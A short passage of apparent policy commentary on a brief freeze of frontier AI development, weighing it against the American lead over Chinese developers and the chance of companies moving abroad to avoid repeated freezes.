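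An American law can't make a Chinese developer stop. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei writes that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 14-day freeze would use up about 4% of a 12-month lead, 8% of a six-month lead and nearly half of a one-month lead. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an international agreement. A company would be unlikely to move its chips, data centres and staff abroad to escape one short freeze, but it might if freezes became frequent.
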